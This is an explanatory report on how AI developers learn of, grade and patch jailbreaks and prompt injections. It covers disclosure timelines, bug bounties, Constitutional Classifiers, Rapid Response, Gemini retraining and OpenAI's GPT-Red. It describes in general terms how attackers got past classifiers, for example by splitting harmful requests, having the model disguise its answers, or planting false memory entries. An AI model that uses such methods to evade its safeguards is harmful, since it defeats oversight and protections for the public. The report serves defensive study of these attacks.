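# How Fast AI Developers Respond to New Jailbreaks and Other Attacks

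## What is a new attack class, and what does responding to one involve?

AI developers use safeguards to stop their models from helping with dangerous tasks, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and people have been finding jailbreaks since the first chatbots went on general release. Each time, the developer has to learn of the technique, judge how serious it is, build a fix and roll it out. No public body records how long that takes, so outsiders rely on a small set of dated disclosures, a few well-documented incidents and some comparative tests.

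### Safeguards

Safeguards usually come in layers. During training, the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check what users ask and what the model answers, and block whatever they rate as harmful. The developer can also review past use for patterns of misuse, and restrict or close accounts. The reason for using layers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that no layer is a perfect defence by itself, but an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic wrote the post after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict the company's newest Claude models in June 2026.

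Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives, setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Each fix involves the same trade-off. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the June report also flagged more routine coding and debugging work.

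### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak as extra content that an attacker wraps around a forbidden request so that the model answers anyway. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives a more formal version. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, and the model returns the response R = M(T(P)). A human or automated judge then compares R with the original request P and returns true or false. The judge does not use the disguised version T(P), because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

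If a model answers a disguised request with something vague and useless, it has failed to refuse, but the jailbreak has not succeeded. Measuring a fix by counting refusals can therefore give a different result from counting useful harmful answers, and a different date for when the fix began to work.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get forbidden content, and its target, which is the model's own safety training. It defines an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate instructions it should trust from text it should not. The form that matters most here is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page.

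Attacks also differ in who is attacking whom. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and that it is often unclear who the victim is. When an instruction is hidden in a web page, the attacker is a third party and the user may well be the victim. An attack can also combine the two. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes injection as the first step, which gets the attacker's text to the model, and jailbreaking as the next, which loosens the model's restraints.

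A leak in the service around the model is a fault in ordinary software that, for example, exposes company data or lets one customer into another's account. Companies handle such faults and jailbreaks through different channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run and concentrate on ordinary software faults. A company's record of patching its software is therefore a poor guide to how fast it deals with jailbreaks. Anthropic adds that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch.

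### One prompt and a whole class

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Kumari's *Explained* describes several, such as asking the model to play a role, obscuring the wording of a request, or starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards a forbidden one. Each family includes endless possible prompts. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, plans to revise its taxonomy of jailbreaks periodically as new strategies emerge. Whether an attack counts as a new class therefore depends partly on whose list you use.

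If a researcher reports one prompt and the developer adds a filter that recognises it, that prompt stops working. But anyone who understands why it worked can write another, which the filter may not recognise. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain*, any particular jailbreak loses its effect as vendors update models and filters, but the underlying weakness persists. CNAS traces this weakness to machine learning itself, because a model learns from examples where the boundary lies between requests it should answer and those it should refuse, and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly.

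Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested lightweight filters on several openly available models without retraining them. The filters reduced the success of straightforward attacks, but long prompts that demanded a lot of reasoning consistently got past them.

A US government test suggests the same is true of the big commercial systems. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, investigators from the Government Accountability Office tested the consumer versions of the four most-used chatbots available in spring 2026. All four refused at first but complied after jailbreaks. The techniques included the gradual, step-by-step kind, which Microsoft had described in 2024. The article does not break down the results by technique, so it cannot prove that this class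 of attack kept working for two years. But it suggests that publicity and patching together had not blocked the well-known families of attack.

Developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks instead of one prompt at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods let defenders do this after seeing a few examples, and on that basis they dispute Google's view that such fixes need long-term effort.

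An attack's class depends on the weakness it exploits, and its breadth is the range of harmful requests it unlocks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests it was blocking out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range. CNAS counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. There is no agreed number of requests or domains that makes a jailbreak universal, so two testers who both report finding none may have been looking for different things.

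### From discovery to publication

First, someone discovers the attack. This may be an outside researcher, a government tester, a criminal, or the developer's own red team (people authorised to try to break the system). A well-meaning outsider then reports it to the developer. Such a report is different from two activities that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates: the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, and the formal notification of an incident to a public authority. A company could do both promptly and still be slow to answer the person who found the flaw.

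The next step is acknowledgement, which developers do not always give. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given chemical-weapon guidance. By his account, he received only an automated response. That is not a substantive reply, so the report still counted as unacknowledged when he and Gleave published in August 2026. This is one case, described only by the reporter.

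The developer then has to judge severity. CNAS recommends that the US government reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on models across the industry. A developer needs to do much the same work to find out whether it faces one prompt or a class of attacks. Until recently there was no shared scale for severity. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft that scores a cyber jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. The total score places the jailbreak at one of five levels. The developer may raise the level, for instance when no near-term mitigation exists, but may not lower it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026)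 compares that system to the standard scoring of software vulnerabilities.

Grading can hold up every later step. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken the model shortly after launch, which Anthropic rejected as not a real jailbreak. A developer that reaches that conclusion, rightly or wrongly, will see nothing to fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", so the promise doesn't cover the time spent confirming severity.

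A first mitigation is often partial, and a full one may come later. CNAS lists options ranging from patching the jailbreak to requiring verified identity or cutting off public access altogether. Withdrawing a hosted model is the only measure that stops every attack on it at once, but it also stops all legitimate use. After a fix, someone should retest the system, preferably someone who did not build the fix. After the June report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic states that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this is the company's own figure and covers only that technique. Its post also doesn't say when it received the report or when the classifier went live, so readers can't calculate an exact time to mitigation from it.

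Publication comes last, under coordinated disclosure at least: the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after an agreed time for fixing.

Each interval needs its own clock.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report | someone outside the developer finds the attack | the developer receives a report |
| Time to acknowledge | the developer receives a report | it sends a first substantive reply |
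| Time to assess | the developer receives a report | it settles on a severity |
| Time to first mitigation | the developer receives a report | it deploys any change that blocks some uses |
| Time to mitigate | the developer receives a report | it deploys a change that blocks most uses |
| Time to full mitigation | the developer receives a report | it deploys a change that blocks nearly all uses, variants included |
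| Time to retest | the developer deploys a fix | an independent tester reports on it |
| Time to publish | the developer receives a report | the finding appears in public |
| Exposure window | someone outside the developer knows the attack | the attack no longer works |

### An invented example

In this made-up example, an outsider finds and reports a flaw on day 0. A filter blocks 60% of attempts from day 20, and a classifier blocks 99% from day 40.

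The developer could truthfully announce a fix in 20 days, since 60% is most attempts. A critic could just as truthfully say 40. Neither number describes how much protection users had in the meantime. For that, weight each day by the share of attempts that still get through. If b(t) is the share blocked on day t, the weighted exposure up to day 40 is the sum of 1 − b(t) over those days:

20 × 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 28 days

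The exposure up to day 40 is thus equal to 28 days with no defence. A developer that skipped the filter and deployed the classifier on day 28 would have done equally well by this measure. After day 40, the remaining 1% adds one day of exposure every hundred days.

The time to mitigate also depends on when the developer learns of the flaw. If the report had arrived on day 15, the time to mitigate would fall to 5 days (or 25, by the stricter standard), while the exposure would stay at 28 days. A developer that learns of a flaw late can therefore have a short response time even when the exposure is long.

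The calculation assumes a steady rate of attempts and attackers who give up after one failure, but real attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would get through at least once about 92% of the time. Against the 99% classifier, the same five tries would succeed about 5% of the time. The day-20 filter therefore made little difference against a determined attacker, and the 28-day figure makes the response look better than it was.

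### Three kinds of developer

Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum in June 2026 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are a reasonable starting list, but membership does not define the category, and SpaceXAI, for example, is not a member. Smaller developers have far less money and staff. Publishers of open-weight models release the models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them. These publishers cannot recall the copies that people already have, whereas a fix to a hosted model can reach all its users at once.

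The open-weight category overlaps the other two because it describes how a company releases a model, while the others describe the company itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the publishers of open weights, and Nvidia, the chip maker, has ample money. A slow response from one of these firms might reflect its resources or the way it released the model, and we can't distinguish these explanations if we group the firms together.

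### Fixes that nobody announces

The main limit on the evidence is that developers never announce most of their fixes. A company that keeps updating its classifiers has little reason to publish a notice each time. Contracts also prevent some disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's closed bounty programme, which forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's terms, which put all findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Companies also share some information privately. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange of jailbreaks and other weaknesses to member firms, and the Forum's *Progress Update* describes some of the material it wants to develop and share as too sensitive for public release.

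A developer that has published nothing about an attack may have fixed the problem within a day, or may never have read the email reporting it. The cases with public dates are probably unrepresentative, since they tend to be ones that a government, a journalist or a frustrated researcher had already forced into the open.

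## How is a fix built, and how fast can it be?

Developers rarely announce individual fixes, but several have described how they build them. Fixes range from a few lines of text to a large training run. The quicker ones tend to stop fewer of the attacks in a class or to block harmless requests more often. Researchers have measured this trade-off in some detail but have published very little about how long each kind of fix takes.

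### Four kinds of fix

The table runs from fastest to slowest. The order reflects how much work each fix involves, not measured times.

| Fix | What it needs | What it costs | How much of an attack class it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban or string filter | An offending account, or wording to look for | Very little computing; a crude filter also blocks harmless text | One person, or close copies of known prompts |
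| New system prompt | Wording that works, and tests to confirm it | A longer prompt on each request; may forbid things users want | Anything from almost none to most, depending on wording and position |
| Retrained safety classifier | Examples of the attack and of harmless use; a small training run | Computing on each request; false positives | Often most variants of a known attack |
| Retrained main model | Many successful attacks paired with correct responses; full testing | The most computing, and a risk of making the model worse | Known attacks well, adapted ones much less |

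After a user is banned, the technique still works for everyone else, and for the banned user too if they open another account, so bans mostly give the developer time to work on another fix. A string filter applies to all users but only stops attacks that resemble the ones its author had in mind.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model reads along with a user's request. Changing it requires no training, but the results vary widely. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four similar defences at Google DeepMind, each of which altered the text that Gemini 2.0 received. Three barely helped. The fourth, a warning not to reveal private information, worked much better, apparently because it came after the untrusted material instead of before it. In one calendar scenario, the strongest attack succeeded 100% of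 the time against the undefended model and 10.8% of the time against the model with the warning, even when the researchers let the attack adapt to it. But a blanket warning also gets in the way when users want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so the developer can replace it without retraining the model. Retraining is slower and doesn't always protect against more attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that when they trained a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. That was one of their reasons for working on classifiers.

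### Rapid Response: learning from one example

In November 2024 a group that included Anthropic researchers tested how much a defender could learn from very few examples of an attack. The method of Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, has four steps:

1. The defender observes one or a few successful uses of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each example and writes variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
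3. The defender trains a guard, which is a classifier that checks incoming requests, on the examples, the variants and a set of harmless requests.
4. The researchers test the guard on new attacks that use the same strategy, and on altered versions of the strategy that it has never seen.

Their benchmark has six attack strategies, including gradual escalation over several turns and requests in cipher. They ran it on three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, each behind the same openly available guard. They compared five defences. One had a language model write string filters, and another had it write a defensive addition to the user's prompt. The other three changed how the system classified requests, by retraining the guard, showing it similar attacks as examples, or training a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts.

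Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and of altered ones more than 15-fold. String filters are faster to build because they need no training run. They also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after a single example, but did noticeably worse on altered attacks.

Much of the gain came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, repeated to fill the dataset, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With the full set of variants, this fell to about 1.3%. All five defences refused somewhat more harmless requests than before, though the increase was minimal for the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues caution that the guard had probably never trained on that kind of everyday chat, so some of its good result may come from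 getting used to the test material.

"Rapid" here refers to the number of examples needed. The experiment did not measure how long a company would take to notice an attack, approve a new guard and roll it out. Training a small guard on a few thousand examples is a modest job for a large developer, so most of the delay probably comes from those other steps.

The altered attacks were also a limited test, because the researchers chose them in advance to imitate what an attacker might try next. A real attacker would probe the retrained guard to find out what still worked, but nobody did that here.

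Later work supports some of this and undermines the rest. Sharma and colleagues, a group that included Peng, found that classifiers became more robust with more training data and more ways of varying it, which fits the result on variants. They named rapid response as one of several defences that should accompany strong classifiers, a smaller role than the "alternative paradigm" of the 2024 paper. Peng and colleagues chose to check only incoming requests because this adds little delay, but that choice now seems weaker because Anthropic's researchers later found attacks that look harmless until the model starts to answer.

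### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, start from a constitution, a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model without safety training generates requests and answers that cover the rules. The developer then translates and paraphrases these, applies known jailbreak techniques to some of them, and trains two classifiers on the result. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

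To deal with a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data instead of collecting examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues say this let them adapt quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development, but they don't say how quickly.

They tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak.

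The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. However, the best evidence of robustness came from the bounty hunters, who had attacked the prototype and not this more practical version.

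Much of the difference between them comes from how the developer sets and trains a classifier. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold takes effect at once and stops more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Better training takes longer, but it can stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved training method to the prototype's subject matter, the refusal rate fell from 44% to about 1.74%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded. A developer in a hurry can accept more false positives at first and reduce them later with better training. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 likewise flagged more routine coding and debugging work.

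Further testing overturned the finding that nobody could break this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk weaknesses in a system of the same type. With four of them, attackers got answers to every target question at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material. Others made the model disguise its answer, so a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it.

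Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheap classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. In the final version the cheap stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Because the model produces that activity anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two scores:

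final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
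| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

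The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, which the classifiers scored in the background. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of requests. The false positives are probably spread unevenly across topics, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

A single weakness is limited evidence for ranking the systems' robustness. If the final version had been no better than the older one, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which is not quite true. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than for greater robustness.

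The two-stage system also shows that a bounty can miss attacks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Retraining against prompt injection

Google DeepMind and OpenAI report that they continuously attack their own models and train on what they find. At Google DeepMind, automated attackers search for hidden instructions that make Gemini leak private data. The developers pair each successful attack with a response in which the model ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, then train the next model on these pairs.

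Shi and colleagues first tested the retrained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that their tools had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then let the attackers adapt to the new model:

| Scenario and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, strongest method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, second method | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, third method | 74.8% | 4.2% |
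| Calendar, strongest method | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, second method | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, third method | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the strongest attack method remained almost as effective on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests. They tested the model alone, without the further safeguards in the public product.

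OpenAI faced the same problem with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can act for the user. At the launch in October 2025, OpenAI said it had built rapid response systems to block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025), but users were already posting prompt injections that worked.

That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described what the company calls a rapid response loop. An automated attacker proposes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and uses the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, to revise the attack. When it finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and also looks for improvements to monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI had already rolled out an agent retrained after one such discovery to all Atlas users. It gives no date for the discovery or the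 rollout, so outsiders can't tell how long the loop took.

By July 2026 OpenAI had a more general attacker, GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still complete their original task, so a defender that refused everything would score badly. The training used as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which is more than most companies can afford.

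OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also found a kind of attack in which the attacker plants a false entry in the model's working notes. OpenAI's researchers had not seen it before, they told MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). The attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Help Net Security reports a rate below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so several rounds of retraining have made this kind of attack much less effective but have not eliminated it.

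The gap between releases is the closest available measure of how long a fix takes. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training every release since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a hard test of direct injections. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's leading model four months earlier. Those four months are the time between two measurements, so a particular fix could have taken much less. Developers can also find flaws faster than they fix them. GPT-Red took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, and the company was still testing the new safeguards when it published the result.

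GPT-5.6 Sol's measured robustness depends on the test. It fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it trained against that attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% for a "stronger" set of injections. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 tries at the 3.8% rate, compared with nearly 1,400 at the 0.05% rate.

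### Can quick patching replace robustness?

Peng and colleagues looked for an alternative to robust models because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. If no defence lasts, a developer might do better to watch for new attacks and patch them quickly.

This only works if the developer sees the attack. The 2024 benchmark assumes that a later review can recognise harmful answers, even if the system can't catch them in time. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly gives reviewers little to find. Automated red-teaming partly solves this, because there is no exposure window if the developer finds and fixes a weakness before any outsider knows of it. But the developer's automated attacker may miss weaknesses that an outsider would find.

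Peng and colleagues accept that patching may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage. Patching suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, because the developer then has time to intervene.

Attackers also adapt, which made a large difference in the Gemini results. A developer that replayed only its old attacks would have measured an 18% success rate and considered the problem mostly fixed, but an adapted attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

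Defenders of patching reply that even an imperfect patch is useful because it makes the next attack harder. OpenAI takes this view, and expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved. Some evidence supports the argument for patching. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find in Anthropic's older classifier system, and the only one that red-teamers found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attacks that get past classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Combining defenses also helps. Adding the warning to the retrained Gemini cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%.

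But in that same calendar scenario, without the warning, the strongest method needed fewer queries to build its best attack on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (4,320). The researchers had estimated that a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10, so even a severalfold increase would deter few people. And once the person who finds a jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can copy it for almost nothing until the developer responds.

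Quick patching therefore works best on top of defences that already stop most attacks. A developer that needs a week to build a new classifier may keep up if a universal jailbreak takes an expert 100 hours to find. If an automated tool can find one for $10, attackers could find many more during that week.

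## How do developers find out about a new attack?

A developer may find a new attack in its own traffic or tests, or learn of it from a government tester, a bounty hunter, another outsider, a public post or a rival company. The largest developers can use all of these routes, while a company with no reporting channel has to notice attacks itself or come across them in public. No developer appears to have published how long it typically takes to detect a jailbreak by any route, and the evidence mostly covers which routes exist and who can use them.

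### Monitoring and internal testing

A company that hosts its own model can check requests and answers for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring among its measures, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, credits OpenAI with regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted. Those reports cover the cases OpenAI caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

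Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says that one purpose of the programme is to test whether the company's monitoring systems can detect vulnerabilities. When an outside participant reports a successful attack, Anthropic can check whether its systems had already flagged it, and how soon. It could calculate a detection rate and a time to detect from these checks, but it doesn't seem to have published either.

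Publishers of open weights can monitor only the copies they host themselves, so they can't see when someone downloads a model and breaks its safeguards on their own computer.

Internal red-teaming can uncover an attack before any outsider knows of it, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did when it planted false entries in a model's working notes. Developers don't always fix the weaknesses they find before release. Meta released Muse Spark even though the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and to prompt injection in agentic settings, where it acts on a user's behalf. Meta described these as active areas of research across the industry.

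### Government and private testers

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release, which gives them a chance to fix a flaw before the public can exploit it. The Future of Life Institute lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute among the testers of GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototype safeguards and unpublished details of its monitoring system. The testers named for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are private organisations. One of them, HandshakeAI, tested how well Muse Spark resisted jailbreaks.

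Outside testing is much less common at other developers. SpaceXAI named no outside testers for Grok 4.1, and Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no outside testing for GLM 5. The institute found no public mention of outside testing for the DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral models it assessed.

Outside testers also work under tight limits. OpenAI gave its testers continuous access for two to three weeks at most. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that caps how much they can do. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A test that lasts a few days could easily miss an attack that takes an expert 100 hours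 to find.

### Who pays for jailbreak reports?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe in detail what happens when outsiders try to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments and ranks developers' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Both have a stake in better reporting channels, which would bring people like them more credit and probably more work. Readers can check most of what they write about company terms, but not their accounts of private correspondence.

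Among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic were found to offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table uses evidence the Future of Life Institute collected until 3 June 2026, except for OpenAI's reward, which is updated to July.

| Developer | Does its bounty cover jailbreaks? | Top reward | When can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: universal ones on biological topics, in a private programme | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
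| OpenAI | Yes: universal ones on biological topics, in a private programme | $50,000 | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Google | No, but it covers other AI flaws | $20,000 | The finder decides, but should give notice |
| Meta | No, only privacy and security flaws | $30,000 for Meta AI | After Meta has had reasonable time to act |
| SpaceXAI | No, only conventional security flaws | $20,000 | After SpaceXAI closes the report |
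| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | The institute found no public programme | None | No terms |

In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks specific to AI. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

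In July OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that bounties open for only a month or two at a time, but applicants must still be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the top reward for a jailbreak.

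### Google's case for leaving jailbreaks out

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers to receive jailbreak reports through its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One is a thumbs-down button that lets users label an answer unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. Another is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe a technique.

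The Rapid Response experiment supports the claim that a few examples of a new attack can be enough to build a defense, at least where the attack resembles old ones. Google's own tests on Gemini support its view that jailbreaks require long-term effort and that no quick fix will end them. But a temporary fix is still useful, and Google can't build one for a jailbreak it hasn't heard about.

The argument about the user's own session is reasonable for a rude answer, which only the person who asked for it will see, but much weaker for instructions on making a weapon, where the victims would be other people.

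Keeping a bounty narrow also limits how many submissions a company has to review. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reports that the company received nearly 10,000 submissions across all its products and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. Jailbreaks are easy to attempt and hard to grade, so a bounty open to everyone would take a lot of work to sort through.

### Does Meta accept jailbreak reports?

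Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks. The detailed table in the Future of Life Institute's index lists Meta AI's programme as only for privacy or security issues, but the index's summary praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", which suggests that jailbreaks are included.

Meta's own rules are consistent with the table. For its language models, Meta asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues", such as the extraction of training data. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice doesn't fit that description, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about the public programme, although Meta doesn't explicitly exclude jailbreaks. The institute's summary appears to be wrong, unless it refers to a programme that Meta hasn't made public.

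Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama models gives one address for reporting risky content and another for reporting violations of the policy. Both are separate from the address for security bugs, and Meta promises no reward for reports sent to either.

Meta can move quickly on a flaw that does fall within its bounty. In late December 2024 a researcher found that Meta AI would show one user's prompts and answers to another. Meta deployed a fix about a month later, on 24 January 2025, and paid him $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*. The flaw was an ordinary software fault, though, not a jailbreak.

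### What the confidentiality terms forbid

The disclosure bans in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty terms have no end date, though Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they take part in it.

These terms matter most when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that it is unclear whether participants can tell the other companies, or a government, without breaking the agreement. The first developer could then fix its own model while the others remain vulnerable and don't know it. Under the older custom in software security, people who found a flaw waited a few months to make it public while the company built a fix, and could privately warn others affected in the meantime.

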